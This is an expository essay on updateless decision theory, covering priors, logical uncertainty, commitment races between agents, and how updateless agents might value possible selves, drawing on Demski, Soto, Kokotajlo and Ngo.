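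The builders have protected the agent by putting a Lizard World of their own into its prior. To do this well, they have to know in advance how long the agent will take to mature and which commitments it should avoid until then. They also have to make sure the false belief doesn't distort its other decisions. Builders who knew all that might find it easier to let the agent learn for ten years and then choose its prior.

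### Limiting what other worlds can demand

The limit on influence between worlds, discussed with Demski's learning conditions, might also limit the influence of Lizard Worlds. Demski's imaginary critic objects that anyone who assumes this limit must explain why reality has it too, or else they are telling people to be deluded. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't forbid Lizard Worlds. He compares the limit to the assumption, common in research on learning, that the environment has no deadly traps. Nobody thinks this is strictly true, but an agent in a world full of such traps couldn't safely explore and learn.

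Diffractor has proposed measuring this kind of influence by how much the probability of an event changes when the agent acts differently in a given situation. One possible limit is that the influence of all the agent's choices on any single event adds up to no more than 1. Suppose the lizards' $1,000,000 reward depends equally on 1,000 choices, including whether to pay Omega. Under this limit, each choice can change the chance of the reward by at most 0.1 percentage points. If p is 0.5, paying Omega costs the agent 0.5 × 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $500 in expected reward and gains it $2,475, so it pays. The limit excludes lizards who withdraw the whole reward after any one of the 1,000 choices, since each choice would then have an influence of 1.

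The lizards can still get their way by making the reward depend on Omega's request alone. The limit restricts their total influence, which roughly means that the agent can expect to defer to its earliest beliefs about once at most. But the limit gives weaker protection if events take a course to which the prior assigned a very low probability, which is especially likely when the prior is bad. The agent might then keep deferring forever.

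The agent's computing power might impose a limit anyway. Demski suggests that an agent can have concrete beliefs about only finitely many links between its acts and other worlds at any one time. A commenter made a related argument that if the lizards have as little computing power as we do, they probably won't use it to think about Earth, and if they have far more, we can't work out what they want, so they have little to gain by trying to influence us. These arguments give some reason to ignore very complicated worlds, but the original example takes only a few sentences to describe, and an agent that has thought of it can easily do the calculation.

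Bargaining between hypotheses is another way to limit Lizard World's influence. Demski asks whether a fair prior could mostly ignore Lizard World because its demands are too greedy. Suppose Omega comes often, the lizards reward the agent in proportion to how often it refuses to pay, and both hypotheses gain nothing without an agreement. If the agent pays a fraction x of the time, the product of the two gains is proportional to x(1 − x). The bargain that maximizes this product has the agent pay half the time, however much the lizards offer.

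*Geometric UDT* distinguishes the agent's honest prior, which represents its beliefs, from a fair prior, whose weights come from the bargain. Demski recommends the fair prior because the honest one may lead the agent to ignore the correct hypothesis completely, even given overwhelming evidence for it. Changing the bargain's fallback to the updateful policy protects most hypotheses from being ignored. But the lizards reward exactly that policy, so paying Omega even once would leave the Lizard World hypothesis worse off than its fallback. The agent therefore always refuses to pay, as the lizards demand.

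### If every world is real

Someone might defend the early prior by arguing that its strange worlds are real. If Tegmark's Level IV multiverse exists, Lizard World is presumably part of it. An agent that refuses Omega would then give something up on Earth but gain a real reward in Lizard World.

Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) gives four interpretations of the weights in a prior.

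| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight represents |
|---|---|
| Only one | The agent's belief that this is the real one |
| All of them | The agent's belief that it is in this one |
| All of them, to different degrees | How real this one is |
| All of them | How much the agent cares about this one |

Dai thinks all four have trouble with arbitrariness. A prior from before any observation should represent total ignorance, but he sees no way to write one down without putting information into it. Even a prior based on program length contains information about which programming language someone chose. Saying that evolution gave us a useful prior doesn't help either, because if evolution resembles a long process of Bayesian learning, that process needed a prior too.

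Dai leans towards the fourth interpretation because people may be free to have arbitrary values, even if they aren't free to have arbitrary beliefs. On this view, an agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5 cares about it as much as it cares about Earth, so the weight can't be mistaken. Learning that it is on Earth doesn't change how much it cares about each world, just as moving to another country needn't make someone stop caring about their family at home.

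A commenter objected that people could then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out as they want. The reply was that people don't care only about those worlds, and that choosing the weights is a task for moral philosophy. The commenter was then asked whether they would put all their money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If not, perhaps they already cared more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point but still suspected that past failures of wishful thinking were evidence about which world was real.

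Wyeth has three objections to this defence. The one he considers most important is that we have no direct reason to believe in the multiverse. Agents reason about many possible worlds to succeed in the real one, and he suspects that the multiverse's supporters have mistaken this tool of thought for a feature of the world. Second, he doubts that any practical agent could reason about the whole multiverse or have preferences over it. Third, he expects agents that cared only about our universe to win out locally.

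The first objection is strong against someone who offers the multiverse as a fact, but it doesn't show that an agent is mistaken if it merely wants to do well in worlds that might have existed. The third objection is about which agents will be common on Earth, and an agent that cared equally about everywhere might accept losing here. That objection matters more to people deciding what to build, because they have to live with the result. The second objection applies even to an agent that accepts the multiverse and doesn't mind losing on Earth, because the agent still has to work out what to do.

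Even if Lizard World and Earth both exist, the defence also doesn't settle how much weight to give each. If the lizards offer $10,000, an agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5 refuses to pay Omega, while one that gives it 0.001 pays. Even if the lizards are real, a person who cares mainly about Earth has no reason to want an agent that will sacrifice Earth's interests to theirs.

### Subjective priors and correct ones

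A subjective prior expresses an agent's own beliefs or concerns, which leaves open whether some priors are better than others. Demski's critic says an agent must trust its own prior because it has no more accurate description of reality. If there is no further standard for judging priors, an agent that starts with p at 0.5 and refuses Omega all its life makes no mistake, and we can say at most that we don't share its prior.

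Few people accept that ordinary beliefs are a matter of taste. Matolcsi finds the subjective view of probability appealing, but he would still think a friend who gave a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot was next door was wrong in some important sense. He doesn't think any formal prior that he knows of satisfactorily explains why. The commenter who brought up the apple god also wasn't sure that priors are subjective, and thought philosophy should work out what they should contain.

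If there is a correct prior, an agent that starts early is safe only if it has that prior or something close to it. Its builders would have to find out what the prior is, and the agent would keep any mistake they made unless they had let it revise its prior later. Someone who believes in a correct prior therefore has reason to want the agent to keep learning about it.

Demski points out that choosing a prior for UDT requires some standard beyond accuracy. The most accurate prior for counterfactual mugging gives tails a probability of 1, and an agent using it refuses to pay. Such a standard has to let the agent treat the coin as fair after it has landed, without letting the agent treat Lizard World as likely after arriving on Earth.

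Demski suggests a test based on frequencies. He would call a coin fair if he could naturally see its toss as one of a series that comes up heads about half the time, with no other pattern he is intelligent enough to exploit. Omega's coin can pass this test, but a 50 per cent chance of Lizard World can pass only if the agent knows of a series of similar cases in which about half of those involved ended up among lizards. An agent can apply the test to a coin only after observing many tosses or hearing about them from others. The test may therefore identify a good prior for an agent that starts late, but an agent with no experience can't use it.

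## How much reasoning should come before commitment

An agent with no experience has observed nothing and worked nothing out. A starting point therefore has to specify both what the agent has seen and how far it has reasoned. Going back can mean returning to a time before a coin landed or before the agent finished a calculation.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A logically updateless agent ranks its policies without using some of what it has since worked out. Macé and colleagues set this subject aside when they proposed open-minded updatelessness. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (September 2023), Wei Dai wrote that it wasn't clear how to make even the most obvious version of logical updatelessness work, and that he knew of no definitive solution.

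### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose Omega bases the counterfactual mugging on a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on learning that the digit was odd. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. An agent that hasn't computed the digit has no reason to favor odd or even, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as it was with the coin. Omega then announces that the digit is odd, and the agent spends an afternoon computing it to confirm this.

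A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, at least as far as the agent knew, but no consistent description of the world has an even digit in that place. An agent that pays therefore gives up $100 for the sake of something impossible, and it can defend this only by what it believed before it did the calculation.

Some mathematical facts are harder to set aside than others. The agent can imagine that one distant digit is even without changing much else that it believes. If the bet were about whether there are infinitely many primes, it would have to set aside much of the reasoning it uses elsewhere. Omega would also have to explain what it means by "what would have happened" if there were only finitely many primes, and the agent might not accept the explanation.

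How Omega chose the question also matters, since it could pick a digit it already knew was odd. As a safeguard, Martín Soto suggests that Omega ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, then use the digit in that position. In comments under Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (February 2018), one reader considered an Omega that offers money if the second prime number is 4. The reader first thought the agent should set aside its own knowledge of primes and model how Omega picked the statement. Demski objected that some muggings are bad deals according to the agent's own prior, and the reader came to agree that the agent probably shouldn't pay.

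They also agreed that the agent should refuse if Omega searches for complicated false statements, even if the agent can't tell that a given one is false. If true statements win the agent $10,000, paying is worthwhile only if more than 1/101 of Omega's statements are true. Demski thought that an agent might even pay when the statement is obviously absurd, if it knew that Omega's method was equally likely to pick a true one.

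An ideal reasoner never has to decide how much of its own thinking to set aside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one called Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he is never uncertain about logical facts. The distant digit of pi is odd, so such an agent's prior gives an even digit a probability of zero, and paying is worth −$100 from any starting point. The tiling theorem that Demski and his co-authors sketched in 2025 also assumes this kind of agent, so it doesn't show how long a limited agent should think.

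### A sum that takes a second

An agent's uncertainty about mathematics sometimes lasts only a moment. Armstrong imagines an Omega that bases its demand on the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. Most people need a second or two to check this, and in that time an agent could in principle commit to paying regardless of the answer. Armstrong thinks the agent should clearly do the multiplication instead. He says the same of some non-mathematical questions that take only a little thought to answer, such as one about a favourite book.

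The expected values alone don't support Armstrong's conclusion. Suppose that in its moment of doubt the agent thinks 323 is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that it wins $10,000 if 323 is wrong. Binding itself to pay is then worth $4,950. Checking first is worth nothing, because Omega can foresee that the agent will refuse to pay if it finds that 323 is right. These values are the same as for the distant digit, so Armstrong's conclusion relies on what the agent will believe a second later.

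A better argument for checking is that evaluating Omega's offer takes arithmetic about as hard as 17 × 19, since the agent has to multiply and subtract to find that paying is worth $4,950. If it goes back to a point before it knew the product, it probably couldn't yet tell whether the offer was any good. With the distant digit, by contrast, it can evaluate the offer long before it knows the answer. The agent has to start from a point where it has reasoned enough to understand the problem, and when the calculation is very easy, there may be no such point before it knows the answer.

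Demski wants an agent ignorant enough to pay Omega but not so ignorant that it misses the structure of the problem and does something random. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, he says there doesn't seem to be a clear line between the two. He asks, for example, how many rules of thumb for spotting primes an agent should use if Omega's bet is on whether a large number is prime.

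Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. If the number isn't prime, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 on learning that the number wasn't prime. About one in 230 numbers of this length is prime. Suppose this one isn't prime but has no small factors. The agent's estimate of the probability that it is prime then changes as follows.

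| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it has 100 digits | 0.44% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It isn't divisible by 2 or 3 | 1.31% | +$32 |
| It isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 1.91% | +$93 |
| It isn't prime | 0% | −$100 |

An agent refuses if it judges from the first row, pays if it has only tried dividing by 2 and 3, and refuses if it has finished the test.

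An agent in the first row can do better by choosing a policy that includes some arithmetic, such as paying only if the number isn't divisible by 2 or 3. A third of all numbers pass this test, so the policy is worth about $11, whereas always paying is worth −$56 and never paying is worth nothing. But the agent has to stop short of letting a complete test decide, because it would then refuse whenever the number isn't prime and never win the $10,000.

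### Choosing a policy early and applying it late

UDT2 is a proposed version of UDT for agents that can think for only a limited time. An agent whose present state of knowledge is Y returns to an earlier state, X, and spends a short time looking for the policy that seems best from there. It then applies that policy to everything it knows now:

find the policy P that maximises E_X[U | P], then do what P recommends given Y

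Here E_X is the expected value according to the beliefs in X, and U is the agent's utility function. (UDT2 uses the agent's present utility function even when X is very early, which is open to question.) The policy can be a program that does long calculations on Y, as long as the agent chooses the program quickly, using the beliefs in X. In the mugging with a digit of pi, X can be any state in which the agent understands the offer but hasn't computed the digit.

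Demski makes a more precise proposal of this kind in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. It uses a logical inductor, which resembles a market where traders bet on mathematical claims. The prices serve as probabilities and improve the longer the market runs. The agent runs the market for a short time, f(n), and uses the prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market for a longer time, n, and gives the new prices to the policy, which picks an act. If f(n) were the square root of n, for example, an agent that thinks for a million steps would choose its policy after the first thousand.

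In the limit of large n, this agent pays in the mugging if the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps. To pay when the digit is easier, it has to choose its policy sooner, when its beliefs are cruder. Demski considers this a trade-off, because an agent that accepts muggings about easier facts also has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

An early choice helps in several other problems. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent plays Newcomb's game against a predictor with less computing power. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether the large box is full, which gives it a reason to take both boxes. But if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to work it out, the agent chooses to leave the $1,000, and the predictor fills the large box.

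Demski also describes an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never having existed. The agent will plant them if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists. But if it starts with axioms about itself or sensory data that reveal its existence, even its earliest choice of policy comes too late. So an agent that wants to leave its own existence open may have to set aside very simple inferences as well as observations.

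One commenter suggested adding another stage, in which a still earlier state decides how the early state should choose. Demski thought it better to respect human intuitions about what to set aside, because an AI system that sets aside too much may hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does. A later reply pointed out that the extra stage adds protection against learning too much, but puts an even less competent state in charge first. Someone else asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski answered that its first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise one.

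No choice of f seems to solve the Troll Bridge problem. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, meaning at random, in order to learn. The agent concludes, by an argument that uses Löb's theorem, that crossing is a bad idea even when it isn't experimenting, so it stops crossing. However slowly f grows, the agent will eventually find this argument before it chooses its policy. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and one reader doubted it.

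How much the choice of early state matters depends on the problem. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the same policy stays better however the agent's probabilities shift. Demski calls such problems "all-upside". He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside" because paying Omega is a gamble that looks good under some priors and bad under others. He thinks an agent might need a separate method for each type. Any reasonably early state will do for all-upside problems, so deciding how long to think is difficult mostly for mixed-upside ones.

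The early state also has to judge whether the answer is still hard to find. A commenter tested this with a model in which the agent can find only short proofs, Omega can find medium-length ones, and proving the digit's value takes a long one. The agent finds that paying gets it −$100 if the digit is odd and $10,000 if it is even, and it pays. But it can't work out what refusing would get it, because it can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is even, in which case Omega would reward everyone. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to prove what the digit is will also be too weak to prove that it is hard to find. Demski replied that the agent could still guess this from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions about hard problems. The commenter allowed that he might be right, so this difficulty may affect only agents that require proof.

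Demski himself calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self.

### Delegating to a better reasoner

In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (October 2017), Scott Garrabrant explains why such an agent is hard to design. Robust delegation is the problem of how a limited agent can direct a more powerful one to do its bidding. People face this problem when they want to direct a powerful AI system, and Garrabrant argues that an agent faces it with its own future self.

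An agent that already knows all of logic can avoid the problem. It will never be a better reasoner than it is at the start, so it can choose a complete policy then, and its later selves can follow the policy without thinking. A limited agent gets better at reasoning over time, and at the start it can't list a response to everything it might later work out. It has to choose a complicated program for its later selves to run without understanding what the program will do.

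For the agent never to conflict with its past self, the same centre of control has to guide it throughout. This centre must be simple enough for the early self to follow, yet the later self must use all its additional ability on the centre's behalf. Garrabrant doesn't offer a design that achieves this, but his comparison shows why UDT2 isn't a full solution. UDT2 specifies when the agent should hand over control, but gives the early self no way to check that it has chosen a good program.

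A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought that anything less than full updatelessness was a waste of time, because an AI system wouldn't keep an inconsistent theory for long, according to the self-modification argument. Demski answered that it may be impossible to combine full consistency with logical uncertainty, and that we might have to give up consistency and look for other ways to get its benefits.

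One option is to use the results of every calculation but set aside observations. A commenter on Soto's essay favoured this rule because it never gives the agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The agent would lose money in muggings based on digits of pi, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of those. If the agent did foresee one, it could bind itself before doing the calculation.

Soto first replied that he doubted there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, though he allowed that this might not matter in practice. The commenter saw no difficulty in counting whatever the agent computes internally as calculation. In a second, more serious reply, Soto said he expects few literal muggings but thinks bargaining between agents can have the same structure, since what one agent works out about another can weaken its position.

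### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and don't care how their present options came about, both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

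When two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other then does best by swerving. Similarly, an agent that commits to demanding a large share of a pie can leave the other to choose between a small share and a fight. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless "is like making a bunch of commitments all at once", so these agents also have a reason to become updateless as early as possible.

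Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. An agent can learn about a rival's commitment by seeing it, by simulating the rival, or just by thinking about what the rival has reason to do. It may therefore want to commit before it has thought much about the game.

One commenter on Soto's essay questioned whether updateless agents could race, arguing that their calculations only reveal what they were always going to decide, so it makes no difference which finishes first. Soto replied that neither agent knows the result in advance. While still calculating, an agent may believe that committing to being aggressive makes the other more likely to give way, for instance because the other is simulating it. That belief gives it a reason to stop thinking and commit.

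Committing early is risky because agents know little when they do it, and two of them may commit without knowing about each other. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver gets 0 for daring when the other swerves, −1 for swerving when the other dares, and −10 if both dare. If each driver thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has irrevocably committed to daring, committing is worth −0.5, while waiting and then swerving is worth −1. Both drivers therefore commit, and both get −10.

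Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up like this. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think briefly about game theory and then change themselves so that they will punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

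Suppose the agents, A and B, have $100 to divide, and B has no use for more than $50. Under the Nash solution, each gets $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets two thirds of the most they could hope for, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has committed to the second solution and B to the first, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully, so they fight, although both would have been better off under either rule.

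An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early may lead them to do so before they are very wise. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He replies that they sometimes do, and that an artificial agent can make a commitment more credible by changing its code. He is not certain that the problem is big. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything.

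### Soto's trade-off

In a 2024 essay, Soto argues that these races are one case of a general trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. An agent that lets its actions depend on information can respond better to its situation, but others who foresee this can exploit it. For example, a driver who swerves on learning that the other has committed to going straight avoids a crash, but also gives the other a reason to commit.

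The trade-off applies to each fact separately. Knowing a digit of pi might help an agent in ways it can't predict, but using that knowledge would cost it $4,950 in expected value if Omega turned up. If the agent knew that the digit would matter only in a television quiz, it could commit to computing the digit for the quiz and then forgetting it. But it usually doesn't know in advance where a fact will be useful or harmful.

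Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If its way of deciding depends on everything it has learned, others can exploit that dependence too. If it doesn't, the agent has already settled what to use from its prior, as an updateless agent does.

The agent has to rely on its prior to judge which facts are safe to use, and Soto thinks no rule can identify the safe facts for every prior. Agents with different priors will adopt different policies, and those policies may clash even if each looked best to the agent that adopted it. More intelligence may not help, because the other agents will be more intelligent too. Soto compares this to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier with skill. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree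 of updatelessness, or coordinate easily without commitment races.

Evolution or competition might favour agents that learn, but Soto is unsure. An agent that commits to aggression does very well against opponents that yield and very badly against the rest, so it may not last long. An agent that always responds to what it learns avoids the worst conflicts, but it may lose most of its resources to agents that exploit it.

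Soto's argument shows that no policy can get the full benefit of both learning and commitment in every environment, but not how often the two conflict in ours. He accepts that most kinds of learning may be safe, and that agents may notice this before they do anything rash. He also reports unpublished results by Diffractor, according to which updateless policies do well in the long run and aren't very hard to compute, as long as the environment doesn't contain too much information that is harmful to learn.

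### Replies, and what they assume about other agents

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that, as described earlier, an updateless agent has no need to avoid information. It can have a policy of daring in general but swerving if it learns that the other car has no driver. Soto agreed, and said his argument was about this kind of agent. It has to decide from its prior which facts its acts should depend on, and it can get this wrong. In the example above, both drivers could have adopted a policy of swerving if they learned of the other's commitment, but neither did because each thought such a commitment unlikely. Yudkowsky's reply works if an agent can predict how others will respond to each policy it might adopt, and their responses depend on what their own priors lead them to expect of the agent.

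Another reply is that an agent needn't give in to a commitment that someone made to exploit it. One commenter proposed that when the other driver has committed to daring, an agent should sometimes dare too, just often enough that the other driver would have done better by cooperating. Suppose the drivers cooperate by tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of −0.5. If the agent dares with probability r against a committed driver, that driver averages −10r, which is worse than −0.5 when r is above 5 per cent. At r = 0.06, the agent itself averages 0.94 × (−1) + 0.06 × (−10) = −1.54, which is 0.54 worse than if it always swerved.

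The commenter would treat disagreements about fairness similarly. Suppose A thinks B's fair share of the $100 is $33.33, and B demands $50. If A accepts with probability 0.66, B gets $33 on average and gains nothing by asking for more than A considers fair. This is much less destructive than committing to fight every time, though about a third of B's demands still end without a deal.

This resistance deters only agents that expected it before they committed and cared about the result. An agent whose prior was that everyone yields will commit anyway, and so may an agent with its own rule against accepting offers it considers unfair. Kokotajlo agreed in a later discussion that refusing to yield can't stop others from doing harm, though it can stop them from benefiting from it. He also pointed out that agents' expectations of each other can slow the race. With the payoffs above, committing to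 dare is worse than waiting if more than one in ten of the agents you might meet will refuse to yield. Kokotajlo thinks many real agents would have learned or evolved defences against exploitation. Another commenter thought it far from clear that such considerations favour fair agents enough to solve the problem.

Parties could also slow the race by delaying when commitments take effect. One proposal would have them register their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the order in which they arrive. Each commitment becomes binding after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it before then. Each party submits a sealed final decision, and only the later party may make its decision depend on the earlier party's. If Alice commits to daring one second before Bob does, he can submit "I withdraw unless Alice withdraws". She keeps her commitment,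 he withdraws his, and they don't crash.

Bob could still insist on daring if he thought Alice would back down, so the proposal relies on both of them expecting the later party to back down. They also have to use the shared system for commitments they could have made elsewhere. And because the system orders commitments by time, it can't do much about agents that have already committed based on their predictions about each other.

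An agent can also choose to delay its commitment. Kokotajlo suggests that it could keep reasoning about the world and bargaining in general, while avoiding detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. It could then use better beliefs to choose a policy, still without knowing those agents' threats. This protects the agent if they expect it to stay ignorant of their commitments until it has chosen its policy. If they expect it to give in once it learns of their commitments, they still have a reason to commit.

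Some people working on the problem would leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and concentrate on limiting the damage when bargaining fails. They study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would be without them. For example, two agents might agree to replace any war between them with a less destructive contest that has the same winner. The agents can keep different priors about who would win, but each has to expect that the agreement won't lead the other to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such arrangements in April 2026.

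## What the agent values before it knows who it is

An agent that follows UDT2 goes back to an earlier state of knowledge to choose its policy, but ranks the policies by its current utility function. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the theory of agency, finds this combination suspicious. If the agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, how can it know what it cares about?

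If an agent's commitments reach back only to its first moment, what it values at that point is hardly in question, because its builders have already given it a utility function. If they reach back further, the agent has no values of its own at that point, but it still needs a way to rank policies. One answer is that it keeps its present values and forgets only its beliefs. Ngo attributes another to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested going back to a position of ignorance about most of one's values as well.

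### Carrying present values back

The first answer works well for counterfactual mugging. An agent that ignores how the coin fell still wants money, because the coin flip doesn't affect how much the agent values money.

Carrying values back to a state of ignorance works less well when the agent had to learn about the thing it values. Suppose a woman who cares about her daughter goes back to a state in which she doesn't know she has one. She could bring with her a concern for whatever children she turns out to have, but that concern is defined in terms of herself, and she no longer knows who she is. She could instead bring a detailed description of her daughter, but then her ignorant self would have a lot of information that could only have come from her later life.

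Values also change. Suppose an agent cares only about music at 20 and only about gardens at 50. At both ages it chooses a policy from the same starting point, but it uses a different utility function and so chooses a different policy. At 20 it would want to stop its older self from spending its savings on gardens, which is the kind of conflict that updatelessness should have removed.

Someone who replied to Ngo thought his question departed from the original theory, which assumed that an agent's preferences stay fixed while its knowledge grows. Under this assumption, an updateless agent keeps the utility function it had at the starting point and ignores any later one. This restores consistency and suits a machine whose builders wrote down what it should want, but a person who tried it would be following the preferences they had as an infant. Ngo agreed that older texts made this assumption,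 but said he was trying to move away from it.

The first answer also needs a clear line between beliefs and values, which the updateless formula doesn't provide. The formula multiplies probabilities by utilities, so different pairs can give the same result. Suppose one agent gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each and values a dollar equally in both cases. A second agent gives heads only 1/4, but values a dollar after heads three times as much as a dollar after tails. Since 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1, both agents give equal weight to a dollar in either case, and they make the same bets. If both then forget their beliefs about the coin, use 1/2, and keep their values, the second agent will give heads three times as much weight as tails. The effect of forgetting on its policy therefore depends on how we divided its attitudes into beliefs and values.

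### A deal between possible agents

To see what the second answer involves, suppose there are two possible agents, A and B, with quite different values. Exactly one of them will exist, and each is equally likely. That agent will have 100 units of resources, each worth 1 by its own values, and can give up 10 of them to produce something worth 30 by the other's values. Neither cares about what the other wants.

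Without a deal, each expects 0.5 × 100 = 50. If both would make the sacrifice, each expects 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60, so both prefer the deal before either exists. But if A turns out to be the one that exists, the sacrifice leaves it with 90 instead of 100, and there is no B to benefit from it or to make one in return. Armstrong would say the deal comes too late for A.

To favour this deal, A only has to leave open whether it or B will exist, and to think that B would do its part. A doesn't need to forget its values, though forgetting them does make a difference when B would do nothing.

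| How we judge the policies | Neither gives | Both give | Only A gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A's values, before either exists | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| By B's values, before either exists | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| By an equal mixture of their values | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| By A's values, once A exists | 100 | 90 | 90 |

An agent that doesn't know whether it will have A's values or B's uses the third row. It wants A to give up the 10 units even if B would never do the same, although refusing is better by A's own values in that case. An agent that doesn't know its values can therefore be required to give up more than it would in a trade. Armstrong leaves this requirement out of his basic model of acausal trade, in which agents that each have some probability of existing sit in separate rooms and may lower their own utility to raise that of others. He assumes that an agent owes nothing to the values it might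 have had, and nothing to other agents' values unless it gets something in return.

The deal is less attractive to an agent that was likely to exist. If p is the probability that A is the one that exists, A gains from the deal when 30(1 − p) is greater than 10p, so p has to be below 75 per cent. At 80 per cent, A expects 80 without the deal and 78 with it. Better terms could still make the deal worthwhile for A. If B would give up 30 units to produce 90 for A, and the terms for A's sacrifice stay the same, A expects 90 instead of 80 and B expects 38 instead of 20. But they have to agree on the odds. If each thought itself 80 per cent likely to be the one that exists, both would turn down the original deal.

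The argument also doesn't limit the sacrifice to 10 units. If the same exchange rate held for all 100 units, the best even-handed deal would have the existing agent use them all to promote the other agent's values. Each agent would then expect 0.5 × 300 = 150, but the one that exists would get nothing it wanted.

### One utility function for every possible agent

The mixture in the third row extends to any number of possible agents:

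choose the policy π that maximises Σᵢ wᵢ × E[Uᵢ | π]

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of possible agent i, wᵢ is the weight the prior gives to having that agent's values, and E[Uᵢ | π] is the expected value of Uᵢ if whichever agent comes to exist follows π. Armstrong warns that allowing trade before existence might reduce acausal trade to maximising "a universal prior utility function". All agents would then pursue the same goal, and an agent's own values would count for no more in its decisions than in anyone else's.

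Agents with unusual values do badly under this arrangement. Suppose an agent's own utility function has a weight of 0.001 and gains 1 from each unit of resources, while a more common function has a weight of 0.2 and gains only 0.5 from each unit. A unit then adds 0.001 to the weighted sum if the agent spends it on its own values and 0.1 if it spends it on the common ones, so the agent should spend all 100 units on the common values. An agent that knew in advance that its values would be unusual might well have rejected this arrangement, because it could expect to lose from it.

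Adding the functions together also requires a common scale. If we multiply all of B's utilities by 10, B makes the same choices, but its wishes count for ten times as much in the sum. The scale doesn't affect the deal in which both give, since A and B each compare 60 with 50 on their own scale. It does matter when only A gives, because A then loses 5 on average and B gains 15. The sacrifice raises the sum only if one unit for B counts for more than a third of a unit for A. Armstrong avoids the problem by giving each agent one fixed function and counting equal gains as equal. Ngo sees no standard way to combine the functions.

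Someone also has to decide which agents belong in the sum. An agent with limited reasoning can't always tell whether a description of another agent is consistent, so it might make sacrifices for the values of agents that could never have existed, much as it might pay Omega because of a value that a digit of pi could never have had.

### Letting the earlier self choose the values

Ngo considered having the ignorant agent choose both a policy and a rule for learning values, V, which takes what the agent later knows and returns a utility function. In his first version, the ignorant agent looks for the policy that does best by the values V returns. He withdrew this version. One fault is that the agent could choose a rule that makes it value whatever is easiest to get.

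Ngo concluded that the ignorant agent needs some earlier preferences, U′, including preferences about how its values should develop. It would choose the policy and the rule that do best by U′. This earlier self might instruct the agent to change what it cares about. Ngo doubts that this is any stranger than instructing it to change its policy, since its present values also came from somewhere. The proposal avoids the fault in the first version, but it moves his original question back a step, to where U′ comes from.

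Ngo expects policies and values to be hard to separate in practice. He mentions people who get very angry when someone mistreats them in a certain way, which makes them harder to mistreat. We could describe the anger as part of what these people value, or as a commitment that came from evolution or their upbringing.

A commenter suggested that the agent could treat its true utility function as unknown and try to maximise it, as Demski's machine does while it learns whether humans value rainbows or puppies. But the commenter thought real agents don't work like this. Such an agent would also give too much influence to possibilities in which it cares about things that are easy to produce.

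Ngo answered that updateless agents already accept trades with this structure. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, one where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and one where the reverse is true. Each world contains one agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only lollipops. Each agent has 100 units of resources, and a unit makes 10 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one. If both agents keep their resources, the paperclip agent expects 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 paperclips. If each agent gives everything to the other in the world where its own item is hard to make, the paperclip agent expects 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000. An updateless paperclip agent in the world where lollipops are easy to make therefore gives all its resources to the lollipop agent.

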